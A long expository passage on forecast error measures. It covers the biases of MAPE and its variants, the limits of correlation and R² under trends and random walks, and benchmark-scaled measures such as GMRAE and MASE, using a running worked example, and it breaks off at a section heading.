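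Prestwich and colleagues give temperature as an example of data without a meaningful zero. Zero is the freezing point of water in Celsius but a different temperature in Fahrenheit. Because MAPE divides each error by the corresponding actual value, changing the scale can reverse a ranking of forecasts. In this invented example, the actual temperatures on two days are 1 °C and 20 °C.

| | Forecasts in °C | MAPE in Celsius | MAPE in Fahrenheit |
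|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 2 and 20 | 50% | 2.7% |
| Model Q | 1 and 25 | 12.5% | 6.6% |

Forecast P is wrong by 1°C on one day, and forecast Q is wrong by 5°C on the other. Q still has the lower MAPE when temperatures are measured in Celsius, because P's error falls on the day when the actual temperature is 1°C and so counts as 100%.

### Why MAPE favours low forecasts

For a positive quantity, the lowest sensible forecast is zero, which has an error of 100%, but the percentage error of a forecast that is too high has no limit. In Blue Yonder's illustration, forecasting 1 when the actual is 7 gives an error of 86%, while forecasting 7 when the actual is 1 gives 600%. Always forecasting zero therefore gives a MAPE of 100% on positive data. In the running example, this beats the naive forecast on MAPE (100% against 126.7%) despite a much higher RMSE (12.1 against 4.6).

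Percentage error favors low forecasts even when no forecast is zero. Suppose next year's actual value is equally likely to be 5 or 15.

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error | Expected percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 67% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 33% |

Forecasts of 5 and 10 tie on absolute error, and 10 does better on squared error. But 5 has half the expected percentage error of 10, because it can never be too high. Percentage error favors low forecasts more strongly as uncertainty grows. In Blue Yonder's simulation of a product that sells 100 a day on average, the forecast with the lowest MAPE is 99 with only Poisson variation and 72 with some extra variation. A shop that ordered 72 a day would often run out.

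Researchers have argued about how to describe this asymmetry and sometimes got it wrong, as Hyndman recounts in *Errors on percentage errors* on his blog, Hyndsight. In 1993 Makridakis compared a forecast of 100 for an actual of 150, which gives an error of 33%, with a forecast of 150 for an actual of 100, which gives 50%. Hyndman admits that he and Koehler reversed the direction in their 2006 paper, where they stated that MAPE penalises positive errors more heavily. With error defined as actual minus forecast, MAPE penalises negative errors more heavily.

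Goodwin and Lawton objected in 1999 that MAPE is symmetric on a percentage scale. If the actual is 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 both have an error of 10%. Both claims are correct, because Goodwin and Lawton held the actual fixed while Makridakis swapped it with the forecast. But a forecaster doesn't know the actual in advance and has to allow for several possible values, as in the example of 5 and 15, so this symmetry doesn't remove the advantage of forecasting low.

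How much this bias affects practice is less certain. Bower (2025) argues in *The Mythical Influence of Metric Asymmetry* that other factors influence forecasters' behaviour much more. That may well be true of people, who also have budgets, sales targets and managers to consider. But when software tries several models and keeps the one with the lowest MAPE, nothing else offsets the bias.

### Repairs

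Several measures are meant to keep the convenience of percentage error while avoiding its failures. In the formulas below, *f* is the forecast, *y* the actual value and *e* the error, as before.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) | $\frac{100}{n}\sum\frac{2\lvert e_t\rvert}{\lvert y_t\rvert+\lvert f_t\rvert}$ |
| Weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) | $100\,\frac{\sum\lvert e_t\rvert}{\sum\lvert y_t\rvert}$ |
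| Median absolute percentage error (MdAPE) | $100\,\text{median}\left(\frac{\lvert e_t\rvert}{\lvert y_t\rvert}\right)$ |
| Mean absolute log ratio | $\frac{1}{n}\sum\left\lvert\ln\frac{f_t}{y_t}\right\rvert$ |

The next table applies them to the running example with three different actuals for year 4. Where that actual is 0, year 4's error counts as the largest when computing the median.

| Measure | A, actual 1 | B, actual 1 | A, actual 0.1 | B, actual 0.1 | A, actual 0 | B, actual 0 |
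|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 57.6% | 26.2% | 620% | 139% | undefined | undefined |
| sMAPE | 24.2% | 30.8% | 31.5% | 51.3% | 32.5% | 55.8% |
| WAPE | 12.5% | 29.5% | 13.7% | 30.9% | 13.8% | 31.0% |
| MdAPE | 9.2% | 29.3% | 9.2% | 30.6% | 9.2% | 30.6% |
| Log ratio | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.60 | undefined | undefined |

All four alternatives put A ahead wherever they are defined. They differ in what they give up to achieve this.

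**Symmetric MAPE** divides by the average of the actual and the forecast, so swapping the two leaves the result unchanged. Several formulas have had this name. Hyndsight traces the idea to Armstrong, who in 1985 divided by *y* + *f* without taking absolute values. That version can be negative or infinite when the data or forecasts are negative. The M3 competition published an equivalent definition. The version in the table, from a 2004 working paper by Chen and Yang, stays between 0 and 200%. All the versions agree when no actual or forecast is negative. Some M3 forecasts were negative, and Hyndman could not reproduce the published results with any of the definitions.

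Symmetric MAPE treats high and low forecasts unequally when they miss the same actual by the same amount. In *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error*, Goodwin and Lawton (1999) found this imbalance particularly marked for large errors. If the actual is 100, a forecast of 150 has an error of 40% and a forecast of 50 has an error of 67%, so low forecasts now receive the heavier penalty. Goodwin and Lawton also found that a larger miss can sometimes get a better score. A forecast of 190 misses by 90 but has an error of only 62%, lower than the 67% for the forecast of 50.

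sMAPE doesn't measure accuracy when the actual is zero either, because every nonzero forecast then has an error of 200%. Models A and B therefore have the same error for year 4 in the last two columns, although A missed by 5 and B by 1. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, adds that if zeros are frequent enough, sMAPE favours a forecast of zero, which is typically useless. He concludes that sMAPE is "either unnecessary or dangerous" and that nobody should use it. The running example supports his objection about zeros, and when actuals are far from zero, ordinary MAPE is easier to explain.

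Hewamalage and colleagues describe two further modifications with similar weaknesses. One replaces the divisor in sMAPE with a fixed number, by default 0.6, whenever the actual and the forecast add up to 0.5 or less. This substitution rarely matters for a series that reaches 1,000, but in a series that stays between 0 and 1 it applies whenever the actual and the forecast average 0.25 or less. The other takes the arctangent of each proportional error, which limits the result to about 1.57. When the actual is zero, every non-zero forecast receives that maximum, however close it was.

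**WAPE** divides the total absolute error by the total of the actuals. Prestwich and colleagues call it the MAD/Mean ratio or weighted MAPE. It is undefined only if every actual in the evaluation sample is zero, and Hewamalage and colleagues say practitioners generally prefer it to MAPE for this reason. It is also easy to explain, since model A's 12.5% means its absolute errors added up to an eighth of the actual total. However, on a single series it always ranks models in the same order as MAE.

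WAPE also differs from MAPE in giving more weight to percentage errors in years with large actuals. Suppose the actuals in two years are 10 and 100. One model misses by 5 in the first year and 1 in the second, and another misses by 1 and 10. The first model has the lower WAPE (5.5% against 10%), but the second has the lower MAPE (10% against 25.5%). On a series with a strong trend, WAPE therefore depends mainly on the years when the level was high. Because its numerator is an absolute error, WAPE can also favour a constant forecast of zero on intermittent data, as MAE does.

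**The median percentage error** is stable because extreme errors don't affect it. Hyndman and Koehler note that Armstrong and Collopy recommended it in 1992, as did Fildes in separate work. Its stability helps when the smallest actuals produce meaningless percentages, but it also hides real failures. Model A's median error would still be 9.2% if it had forecast 500 for year 4. Hewamalage and colleagues make the same objection for intermittent series, where errors at zero actuals may be important to the user. With only eight forecasts, the median is the average of the two middle errors, and the other six affect it only through their rank.

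**Log ratios** treat forecasts that are too high or too low by the same factor equally. Forecasting 7 for an actual of 1 and forecasting 1 for an actual of 7 both give an error of 1.95. Small errors are close to ordinary percentage errors, so a forecast 10% too high has an error of 0.095. Near zero, dividing the actual by ten adds about 2.3 to that year's error, but multiplies a percentage error by about ten. Because the log error grows more slowly, its expected value stays finite even when actuals have a positive, bounded density close to zero, so the average settles toward a fixed value as the sample grows.

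Log error may still depend heavily on one year in a short sample. When the actual for year 4 is 1, that year accounts for 73% of model A's total log error, compared with 87% of its total percentage error. Log ratios also need forecasts and actuals that are strictly positive. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a common workaround, adding 1 to both before taking logarithms, but the effect of the 1 depends on the units. If A's forecast is 5 and the actual is 0, both in thousands, the error for that year is 1.8, but it rises to 8.5 when the same quantities are recorded in single units.

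## The case for correlation, and what it leaves out

A steady shortfall in the forecasts increases RMSE, MAPE and their variants, but it does not affect the correlation coefficient, r. Adding 100 to every forecast, or doubling every forecast, leaves r unchanged because r depends only on how closely forecasts and actuals follow a straight line. This suits some users, such as a grain merchant who may only want to know which years will bring large harvests. Forecasts that are always 20% too low still put the years in the right order, and anyone who knows about the shortfall can correct it. r also has no units, so an analyst can compare its value for forecasts of a river's flow and a power station's output.

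Weather forecasters have relied on a form of correlation for decades. Correlating raw temperatures would flatter almost any forecast, because summer is warmer than winter and even a calendar gets that right. They therefore subtract the long-term average for the place and season, *C*, from both forecast and observation, and correlate the differences, which they call anomalies:

$$\text{AC}=\frac{\sum (f-C)(y-C)}{\sqrt{\sum (f-C)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (y-C)^2}}$$

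A second version, called centred, also subtracts each series' average anomaly. Only the centred version is insensitive to bias, although JWGFVR describes the anomaly correlation that way. In JWGFVR's example of ten daily temperature forecasts, with a long-term average of 14 °C, the centred version is 0.914 and the uncentred version is 0.904. Adding 5 degrees to all ten forecasts leaves the centred version at 0.914 but lowers the uncentred version to 0.64.

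Correlation may also have an advantage when forecasts are few. In the Deutsche Bundesbank discussion paper *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2018) developed two kinds of test for whether forecasts are informative, meaning that their expected squared error is smaller than the variance of the outcome. One kind compares these two quantities directly. The other checks whether forecasts and outcomes are positively correlated. In simulations where the forecasts contained no information, each test should have wrongly found them informative 5% of the time. With 50 forecasts from a model first fitted to 200 observations, the squared-error tests did so about 11% of the time and the correlation tests about 2%.

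The correlation test's caution also makes it more likely to miss weak but informative forecasts. When forecasts accounted for 4% of the variance, it detected this in 33% of simulations with 50 forecasts and 100 initial observations, against 50% for the squared-error test, though the squared-error test's extra false alarms probably explain part of the gap. The two tests also disagreed about real forecasts of growth in consumer spending. Across eight economies, forecasts remained informative for a median of three quarters ahead by the correlation test and half a quarter by the squared-error test. For Britain, the correlation test found information three quarters ahead, while the squared-error test could not show that even estimates for the current quarter were informative. Breitung and Knüppel suggest bias as a reason, since a biased forecast can move with the actuals and still have large errors.

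Some researchers also use r to choose between models. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid Neural Network Models for Natural Gas Spot Price Time-Series Forecasting*, forecast the daily percentage change in the main American gas price and kept the settings with the highest r on validation data. They argue that a single extreme day can dominate RMSE, MAE and R² when prices spike. But r is vulnerable to extreme values too. Suppose forecasts and actual values each have a standard deviation of 1 over seven years and are uncorrelated. If both are 10 above their seven-year averages in an eighth year, adding that year raises r from 0 to 0.93.

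### How r enters the squared error

MSE equals the squared bias plus the variance of the errors, and that variance depends partly on r. Each error's deviation from the mean error is the actual's deviation from its own mean minus the forecast's deviation from its own mean. Squaring that difference and averaging over the sample gives

$$\text{MSE}=(\bar f-\bar y)^2+s_f^2+s_y^2-2\,r\,s_f\,s_y$$

where $s_f$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of the forecasts and actuals, calculated with *n* as the divisor. The last term comes from the cross product, whose average is the covariance, $r\,s_f\,s_y$. For the running example, the terms are as follows.

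| | Difference of means, squared | $s_f^2$ | $s_y^2$ | $2\,r\,s_f\,s_y$ | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.14 | 11.98 | 24.75 | 34.00 | 2.875 |
| Model B | 10.56 | 11.94 | 24.75 | 34.25 | 13.0 |
| Naive | 0.77 | 17.86 | 24.75 | 22.00 | 21.4 |

Models A and B are almost identical in every column except the first and the last. Bias adds 10.56 to B's MSE but does not affect its r.

The formula also helps with judging how high r needs to be. If forecasts are unbiased and vary as much as the actuals do, it reduces to

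$$\text{MSE}=2\,s_y^2\,(1-r)$$

At r = 0.5 the MSE equals $s_y^2$, so such forecasts are no more accurate than a constant forecast equal to the average of the actuals. At r = 0 their RMSE is 41% higher than the constant forecast's. Reducing the swings of the forecasts would lower the error in both cases without changing r.

### Potential and actual skill

Dividing the MSE by the variance of the actuals and subtracting the result from 1 gives a skill score, with the average of the actuals as its benchmark. Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who distinguished the aspects of forecast quality, showed that it has three parts:

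$$1-\frac{\text{MSE}}{s_y^2}=r^2-\left(r-\frac{s_f}{s_y}\right)^2-\left(\frac{\bar f-\bar y}{s_y}\right)^2$$

The two terms after r² are squares, so they can only lower the score, and r² is the highest skill the forecasts could reach with their level and spread corrected. The second term, conditional bias, is zero when $s_f = r\,s_y$, so forecasts should vary less than the actuals, and less still as the correlation weakens. The third term is ordinary bias.

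| | r² | Conditional bias | Bias | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Model B | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

r² is 0.974 for A and 0.993 for B, so B has slightly more potential skill, but its actual skill is about half of A's. Both models also have some conditional bias because their forecasts are too flat. Each model's forecasts have only 70% of the standard deviation of the actuals, when they should have about 99%.

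Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, concluded that the squared anomaly correlation measures potential rather than actual skill. They applied the decomposition to a small sample of forecasts of atmospheric pressure patterns, one to ten days ahead. After about four days, actual skill was considerably below potential skill, mainly because of conditional bias. The forecasts varied too much because the model kept producing detailed weather features at ranges where nobody could predict them. For example, a forecast with r = 0.4 that varies as much as the actuals has a potential skill of 0.16 but an actual skill of −0.20, even with no overall bias.

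Murphy (1995) later argued, in *The coefficients of correlation and determination as measures of performance*, that r and r² alone are not enough to draw firm conclusions about how good a forecast is, or which of two is better. The World Meteorological Organization adopted a similar position for forecasts from a month to two years ahead. In its *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, it asks centres that issue single-valued forecasts to report all three parts of the skill score: the correlation, the ratio of the variances, and the bias.

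### When recalibration is realistic

Potential skill matters only if someone can make the correction. The usual method, recalibration, regresses past actuals on past forecasts and applies the resulting line to new forecasts. When fitted to all eight years, the line for model B multiplies each forecast by 1.43 and subtracts 0.12, which cuts B's MSE from 13.0 to 0.18. The line for model A cuts A's MSE from 2.875 to 0.64. B looks better after recalibration, but both lines use actuals that nobody knew when the forecasts were made.

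A fairer test is to fit the correction to years 1 to 4 and apply it to years 5 to 8. The middle column below shows the results of adding each model's mean error from the first four years to its forecasts, and the last column shows the results of using a regression line fitted to those same years.

| MSE in years 5–8 | As issued | Level corrected | Level and spread corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.00 | 3.81 | 2.65 |
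| Model B | 17.50 | 3.75 | 1.13 |

Recalibration removes most of B's error, because B's shortfall followed a regular pattern, but it makes A worse. A's one bad miss came in year 4, so the regression stretched A's forecasts to compensate, which pushed good forecasts for later years too high. It raised the year 8 forecast from 17 to 20.8, when the actual value was 18. Recalibrated B is still slightly less accurate than A's original forecasts. Four years is a very small sample, but someone who makes one forecast a year has to start with a small one.

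The expected cost of estimating the line is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that the true relation between actuals and forecasts is a stable straight line, that the forecasts and the scatter around the line are normally distributed, and that all the years are independent. With *m* past pairs, estimating the line raises the expected squared error of new forecasts above the scatter around the true line by this factor:

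$$\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right)\frac{m-2}{m-3}$$

The factor is 1.35 for 8 pairs, 1.11 for 20 and 1.07 for 30. With eight past forecasts, recalibration therefore helps on average only if the two biases add more than 35% to the squared error that would remain after a perfect correction. Model B's biases easily exceed that threshold in the example, but most models are less biased than B.

Weather centres can run today's model on the weather of past decades, which gives them many forecasts to calibrate it with. According to the *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, most centres correct the mean and variance of their long-range forecasts before issuing them. An economic forecaster with twelve published annual forecasts, whose method changed twice in that time, has no comparable record, so r describes a corrected forecast that the user is unlikely to receive.

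### Why trends raise r

For the earlier series that rises by exactly 5 every year, the naive forecast is always 5 too low, but r is exactly 1 because the forecasts and actuals lie on a straight line. The year number, which is not a forecast of anything, would also have an r of 1.

Real trends are noisy, so r depends on the length of the evaluation sample. Suppose a series rises by 1 a year, with random variation around the trend that has a standard deviation of 2. A forecaster who knows only the trend has an RMSE of about 2 over any period. But r is about 0.75 over 8 years and about 0.985 over 40, because the trend accounts for more of the total variation in a longer sample. Comparing r between short and long samples can therefore mislead, even though r has no units.

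A series can drift without a steady trend. Share prices, for example, behave much like a random walk. In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, Sitaula and Opitz (2026) forecast the next day's close of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over about 966 trading days. They point out that r is often above 0.99 on such data for any model that stays close to the previous level, which limits its use for telling models apart. The networks' results in the table are averages over 30 training runs.

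| Forecast | RMSE, index points | r |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 53.16 | 0.9973 |
| Best of five linear models | 54.63 | 0.9971 |
| Best neural network | 53.97 | 0.9972 |
| Worst neural network | 58.79 | 0.9967 |

No model had a lower average RMSE than the naive forecast. From the best network to the worst, RMSE rose by 9% but r fell by only 0.0005. A reader who saw only r = 0.997 might think the models could predict the market, but the naive forecast, which never predicts any movement, did at least as well.

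Breitung and Knüppel explain that when a series wanders without returning to a fixed level, the variance of the actuals keeps growing as the sample lengthens, but the error of a one-step forecast does not. The share of variance that the forecast accounts for therefore approaches 1, even if the forecast cannot predict any change. They advise testing forecasts of the changes instead.

### Nonsense correlation

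A forecast can also have a high r with an unrelated drifting series. The statistician Udny Yule demonstrated this in 1926 with pairs of independently generated random walks and called the result "nonsense correlation". Zhu and Xie (2026) recount in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* that Phillips showed in 1986 that the problem persists as the sample grows, and that Ernst and colleagues calculated its size in 2017. For long independent random walks, the variance of r is about 0.241, a standard deviation of 0.49.

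With *n* independent pairs of unrelated values, the variance of r is 1/(*n* − 1), so forty pairs give a standard deviation of 0.16. For two unrelated random walks, the variance is 0.241, which is what about five such pairs would give, and r stays that unreliable even with a thousand years of data.

More data does not help, because each value of a random walk contains all the earlier shocks. A walk that has wandered above its average tends to stay there for a long time, and another walk will often stay on one side of its own average during the same stretch. A longer record contains longer stretches instead of more independent ones. A very long random walk looks like a shorter one when its plot is shrunk to the same size.

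In November 2026, Xie and Zhu showed in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* that correlating ranks is not safer, even though ranks discard the size of the values. Spearman's coefficient is the correlation between the ranks of the two series. Kendall's compares every pair of dates and counts how often the same date has the higher value in both series.

| Coefficient | Variance, long independent random walks | Standard deviation | Variance, *n* unrelated independent pairs |
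|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.241 | 0.49 | about 1/*n* |
| Spearman | 0.222 | 0.47 | about 1/*n* |
| Kendall | 0.108 | 0.33 | about 4/(9*n*) |

Kendall's coefficient varies less than Pearson's across unrelated random walks, but it also varies less for ordinary data. Relative to its usual variance, it is affected as badly as Pearson's. The standard significance tests also fail. With 2,000 observations, a relation counts as significant at the 5% level if Spearman's coefficient exceeds 0.044 or Kendall's exceeds 0.029 in absolute value, and unrelated random walks nearly always exceed these limits. Zhu and Xie found the same problem in distance correlation, which is designed to detect relations of any shape. It exceeded 0.3 for 82% of 2,000 simulated pairs of independent walks with 5,000 values each.

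This matters most for models that do not start from the last known value. A regression that forecasts a country's energy use from another drifting series, or a set of twenty-year projections made on a single date, can follow the actual values for decades by chance. One-year forecasts that start from last year's figure have a high r because this year's figure is usually close to last year's.

Series that keep returning to a stable average are less troublesome. Ernst and Huang (2025), in *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation*, studied pairs of independent series in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a random shock. If the fraction is between −1 and 1, r approaches zero as the sample grows, though it can do so slowly. By a standard large-sample approximation, forty years of two such series give as much information about r as 24 independent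 pairs if the fraction is 0.5, and as about 9 if it is 0.8.

### Correlating the changes

The usual remedy for drift is to correlate changes instead of levels. Subtracting the last known actual value from the forecast gives the predicted change, and subtracting it from the new actual value gives the actual change. This removes the advantage of starting from last year's figure. In simulations by Zhu and Xie, the average distance correlation between the random walks stayed near 0.5 at every sample size, while the average between their yearly shocks fell from 0.24 with 50 values to 0.025 with 5,000.

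| | r of levels | r of changes | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.987 | 0.947 | 7 of 8 years |
| Model B | 0.996 | 0.943 | 5 of 8 years |
| Naive | 0.523 | undefined | none |

The naive forecast always predicts a change of zero, so its predicted changes have no variance and r is undefined. That is a more sensible result than 0.997 for the stock index. Switching to changes also reverses the ranking of A and B, but their correlations differ by only 0.004, far too little to separate them.

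Correlating changes does not deal with bias. B's forecasts are too low, so B predicted a fall in six of the eight years, while the actuals fell in only three. It got the direction wrong in years 2, 7 and 8 but still has an r of 0.943. Liu and colleagues, who forecast changes directly, also found that r and direction can disagree. The network that most often predicted the right direction, on 55% of days, had an r of 0.10, while the one with the highest r, 0.30, was right on 54%.

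Subtracting the last actual value from both the forecast and the outcome also introduces a correlation of its own. Suppose each year's value is an independent draw around an average of 50. A forecaster who says 50 every year predicts a rise after every low year and a fall after every high one. Because the predicted and actual changes both subtract the same last value, their correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. These forecasts do beat the naive one, but they contain no information about any particular year beyond the average.

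Correlating changes is therefore better for series that drift, and correlating departures from a long-term average is better for series that return to one. A few dozen annual values are often too few to show which kind a series is. In the running example, a constant forecast of 11 has an r of 0.36 for changes, although its r for levels is undefined.

### r² is not always R²

Two different quantities go by the name R², the "coefficient of determination". One is r², the square of the correlation. The other compares the forecast errors with the variation in the actuals:

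$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum (y_t-f_t)^2}{\sum (y_t-\bar y)^2}$$

R² is the skill score against the sample average, so it penalises bias. It equals r², the squared correlation, for a least-squares regression with a constant term, scored on the data used to fit it, which is probably why people confuse them. On new data they can differ widely, as they do for Model B, which has an r² of 0.993 and an R² of 0.47. R² is negative whenever the forecasts do worse than the average of the actuals, while r² can never be negative, even if forecasts consistently move the wrong way.

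Liu and colleagues reported r, R² and RMSE for five neural networks on the same 160 days. RMSE is in percentage points of daily price change.

| Network | r | R² | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid CfC | 0.301 | 0.057 | 7.84 |
| LTC | 0.255 | 0.054 | 7.85 |
| Strict CfC | 0.106 | −0.053 | 8.29 |
| LSTM | 0.104 | −0.013 | 8.13 |
| CT-LTC | 0.097 | 0.008 | 8.04 |

All three measures agree on the two best networks, but they rank the other three in opposite orders. Strict CfC has the highest r of the three and the worst RMSE. The differences in r are too small to matter, so it is safer to conclude that r cannot separate these three. The baseline regression, with 2,615 forecasts, is a more extreme case. Its r was about −0.04, so r² was close to zero, which suggests only that the forecasts were useless. But its R² was −91 because its RMSE was almost ten times the standard deviation of the price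 changes, a difference that would have mattered to anyone trading on the forecasts.

A paper that reports R² should therefore give the formula. If R² comes from a regression of actuals on forecasts, it equals r² and describes the forecasts after a correction fitted to the evaluation data.

### How uncertain r is

Even without trends or bias, r is imprecise in a small sample. The usual interval relies on a transformation devised by Ronald Fisher:

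$$z=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

If the pairs are independent and jointly normal, z is roughly normal with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For r = 0.9 and 20 pairs, z is 1.472 and its standard deviation is 0.243. Going 1.96 standard deviations either way gives 0.997 and 1.948, which convert back to an interval for r from 0.76 to 0.96.

| Independent pairs | 95% interval when r = 0.9 |
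|---|---|
| 8 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 40 | 0.82 to 0.95 |

For 20 pairs, the interval for potential skill (the squared correlation) runs from 0.58 to 0.92, which is too narrow for most annual series because successive years are rarely independent. If each series has a correlation of 0.5 between one year and the next, and this fades over longer gaps as it does in Ernst and Huang's series, 20 years carry about as much information as 12 independent pairs. The interval for the correlation itself then widens from 0.76–0.96 to 0.67–0.97. The formula does not apply to a random walk in levels.

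To account for dependence between days, Liu and colleagues drew blocks of consecutive forecasts and actuals at random, joined them into a new sample of 160, recalculated r, and repeated this 300 times. For the LSTM network, whose r was 0.10, 95% of the results fell between −0.06 and 0.29. The two best networks had intervals of 0.19 to 0.40 and 0.16 to 0.37, which overlap almost completely. Overlap is not a proper test of the difference, because both networks forecast the same days and an unusual day affects both. But with eight years, an r of 0.947 for changes has an interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.99 even if the years are independent, so model A's lead of 0.004 over model B is no reason to prefer it.

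## The case for measuring error against a benchmark

A MAPE of 1% can be poor for a series that hardly moves, while 15% would be good for a harvest that usually rises or falls by 40%. Whether an error is large depends on how hard the series is to forecast, and the error of a simple forecast of the same series gives a rough idea of that difficulty.

Some forecast error is unavoidable. *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?* points out that data always contain some randomness, whereas bias can in principle be avoided. In a random walk, the naive forecast's error comes entirely from that randomness.

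Dividing a model's error by a benchmark's error also removes the units, without dividing by the actuals. Zeros, negative values and an arbitrary zero point therefore cause no special trouble. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies both errors by 1.8, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

### Relative measures, yearly ratios and scaled errors

Analysts compare a model's error with a benchmark's in several ways. In the formulas below, $e_t$ is the model's error in year *t* of the evaluation sample, $b_t$ is the benchmark's error in the same year, and $x_1,\dots,x_T$ are the values in the fitting data.

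| Construction | Measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of whole-sample measures | Relative MAE | $\frac{\sum\lvert e_t\rvert}{\sum\lvert b_t\rvert}$ |
| | Relative RMSE | $\sqrt{\frac{\sum e_t^2}{\sum b_t^2}}$ |
| | Skill score | $1-\frac{\sum e_t^2}{\sum b_t^2}$ |
| Average of yearly ratios | Mean relative absolute error | $\frac{1}{n}\sum\frac{\lvert e_t\rvert}{\lvert b_t\rvert}$ |
| | Geometric mean relative absolute error (GMRAE) | $\left(\prod\frac{\lvert e_t\rvert}{\lvert b_t\rvert}\right)^{1/n}$ |
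| Error scaled by past changes | MASE | $\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum\lvert e_t\rvert}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\lvert x_t-x_{t-1}\rvert}$ |

Relative RMSE with the naive forecast as benchmark is also known as Theil's U2, after the economist Henri Theil. Armstrong and Collopy proposed the yearly ratio in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* partly because it is easier to explain. If the actual value is 115, a model forecast of 120 is off by 5 and a naive forecast of 105 is off by 10, so the ratio is 0.5. Percentage errors would give the same ratio, because both errors are divided by the same actual value. Armstrong and Collopy averaged these ratios over many series, but the same formulas work for many years of one series.

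The next table applies the measures to the running example, with the naive forecast as the benchmark. For MASE, it uses an assumed average absolute change of 2.5 a year in the fitting data.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative MAE | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Relative RMSE | 0.37 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Skill score | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Mean of yearly ratios | 0.46 | 1.49 | 1 |
| GMRAE | 0.39 | 0 | 1 |
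| MASE | 0.55 | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Like WAPE, relative MAE and MASE rank models on a single series in the same order as MAE, so they don't help choose between A and B. They do help show whether either model is worth using. A beats the naive forecast on every measure. B beats it on some measures but loses on the mean of yearly ratios, even though its GMRAE of 0 is the best possible score.

### When a forecast is nearly right

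B's GMRAE is 0 because B was exactly right in year 4, and a single zero ratio makes the product zero. If the naive forecast had been exactly right in a year when B was not, that year's ratio would have been infinite. Armstrong and Collopy dealt with both cases by replacing ratios below 0.01 with 0.01 and ratios above 10 with 10. This raises B's GMRAE to 0.72, but the result depends on an arbitrary limit. With a lower limit of 0.001 it would be 0.54, and with 0.1 it would be 0.96.

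The ordinary mean of the ratios is even more fragile. Suppose the actual value in the year before the example begins had been 10.1 instead of 11, with A's and B's forecasts unchanged. The naive forecast would then have missed year 1 by 0.1 instead of 1.

| Measure | A, miss of 1 | A, miss of 0.1 | B, miss of 1 | B, miss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative MAE | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Mean of yearly ratios | 0.46 | 1.58 | 1.49 | 4.87 |
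| GMRAE, with limits of 0.01 and 10 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

The mean of the yearly ratios now makes A look much worse than the naive forecast, although A was closer in every year except the first. A longer record would not solve this, because the expected ratio is infinite if the actual can fall arbitrarily close to the benchmark. The expected MAPE is infinite for the same reason when actuals can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

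Forecasters do best on this measure by copying the benchmark, because copying gives a ratio of 1 every year, while any other forecast has an infinite expected ratio. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* shows more generally that such measures can reward forecasts that are too low or too high.

Extreme ratios are not especially rare in annual data. Armstrong and Collopy calculated the ratios of several methods on 90 annual series. For one-year-ahead forecasts, 2.1% of the ratios were below 0.01 or above 10. At that rate, if years were independent, about one in six sets of eight forecasts would contain at least one extreme ratio. When they added up the errors over all horizons before dividing, the share fell to 0.3%. Relative MAE has the same protection because it adds up the errors over the years before dividing.

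GMRAE is more stable than the ordinary mean, but it gives very small errors a lot of influence. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, compared two methods with the same error variance, one with normally distributed errors and the other with errors that are usually smaller but occasionally very large. The two have the same expected squared error, but the second has a GMRAE of about 0.69 relative to the first. Its relative MAE would be 0.80, so GMRAE exaggerates its advantage even by the standard of absolute error.

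### The argument for MASE

MASE avoids dividing by a single year's error because its denominator is an average of past changes. That average is zero only if every value in the fitting data is the same, so MASE stayed finite on the series that gave Hyndman and Koehler infinite values of MAPE. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, they also point out that relative MAE needs several forecasts of the same series. MASE needs only one, so it suits a competition in which each method forecasts thousands of series from a single date. They proposed MASE as the standard measure.

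Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, supports scaled errors with an argument from significance testing. The Diebold-Mariano test checks whether the average difference between two models' losses is zero, and it relies on those losses having a finite mean and variance. Dividing every error by the same number keeps the mean and variance finite, but dividing each error by the naive forecast's error for that period does not. Franses simulated 10,000 sets of 1,000 forecasts from two competing models. The test statistic followed its expected bell curve for squared, absolute and scaled errors, but not for percentage errors or ratios to the naive forecast's error.

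This supports MAE just as much as MASE, because on a single series MASE's constant divisor cancels out of the test statistic and the two measures give exactly the same result. The simulation also put percentage errors at a disadvantage, because its actual values were centred on zero. Ratios to the naive forecast's error have a more general problem, because the divisor is close to zero whenever the series hardly changes, which can happen in some years even when its values are near 1,000.

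### Why a MASE above 1 can still beat the naive forecast

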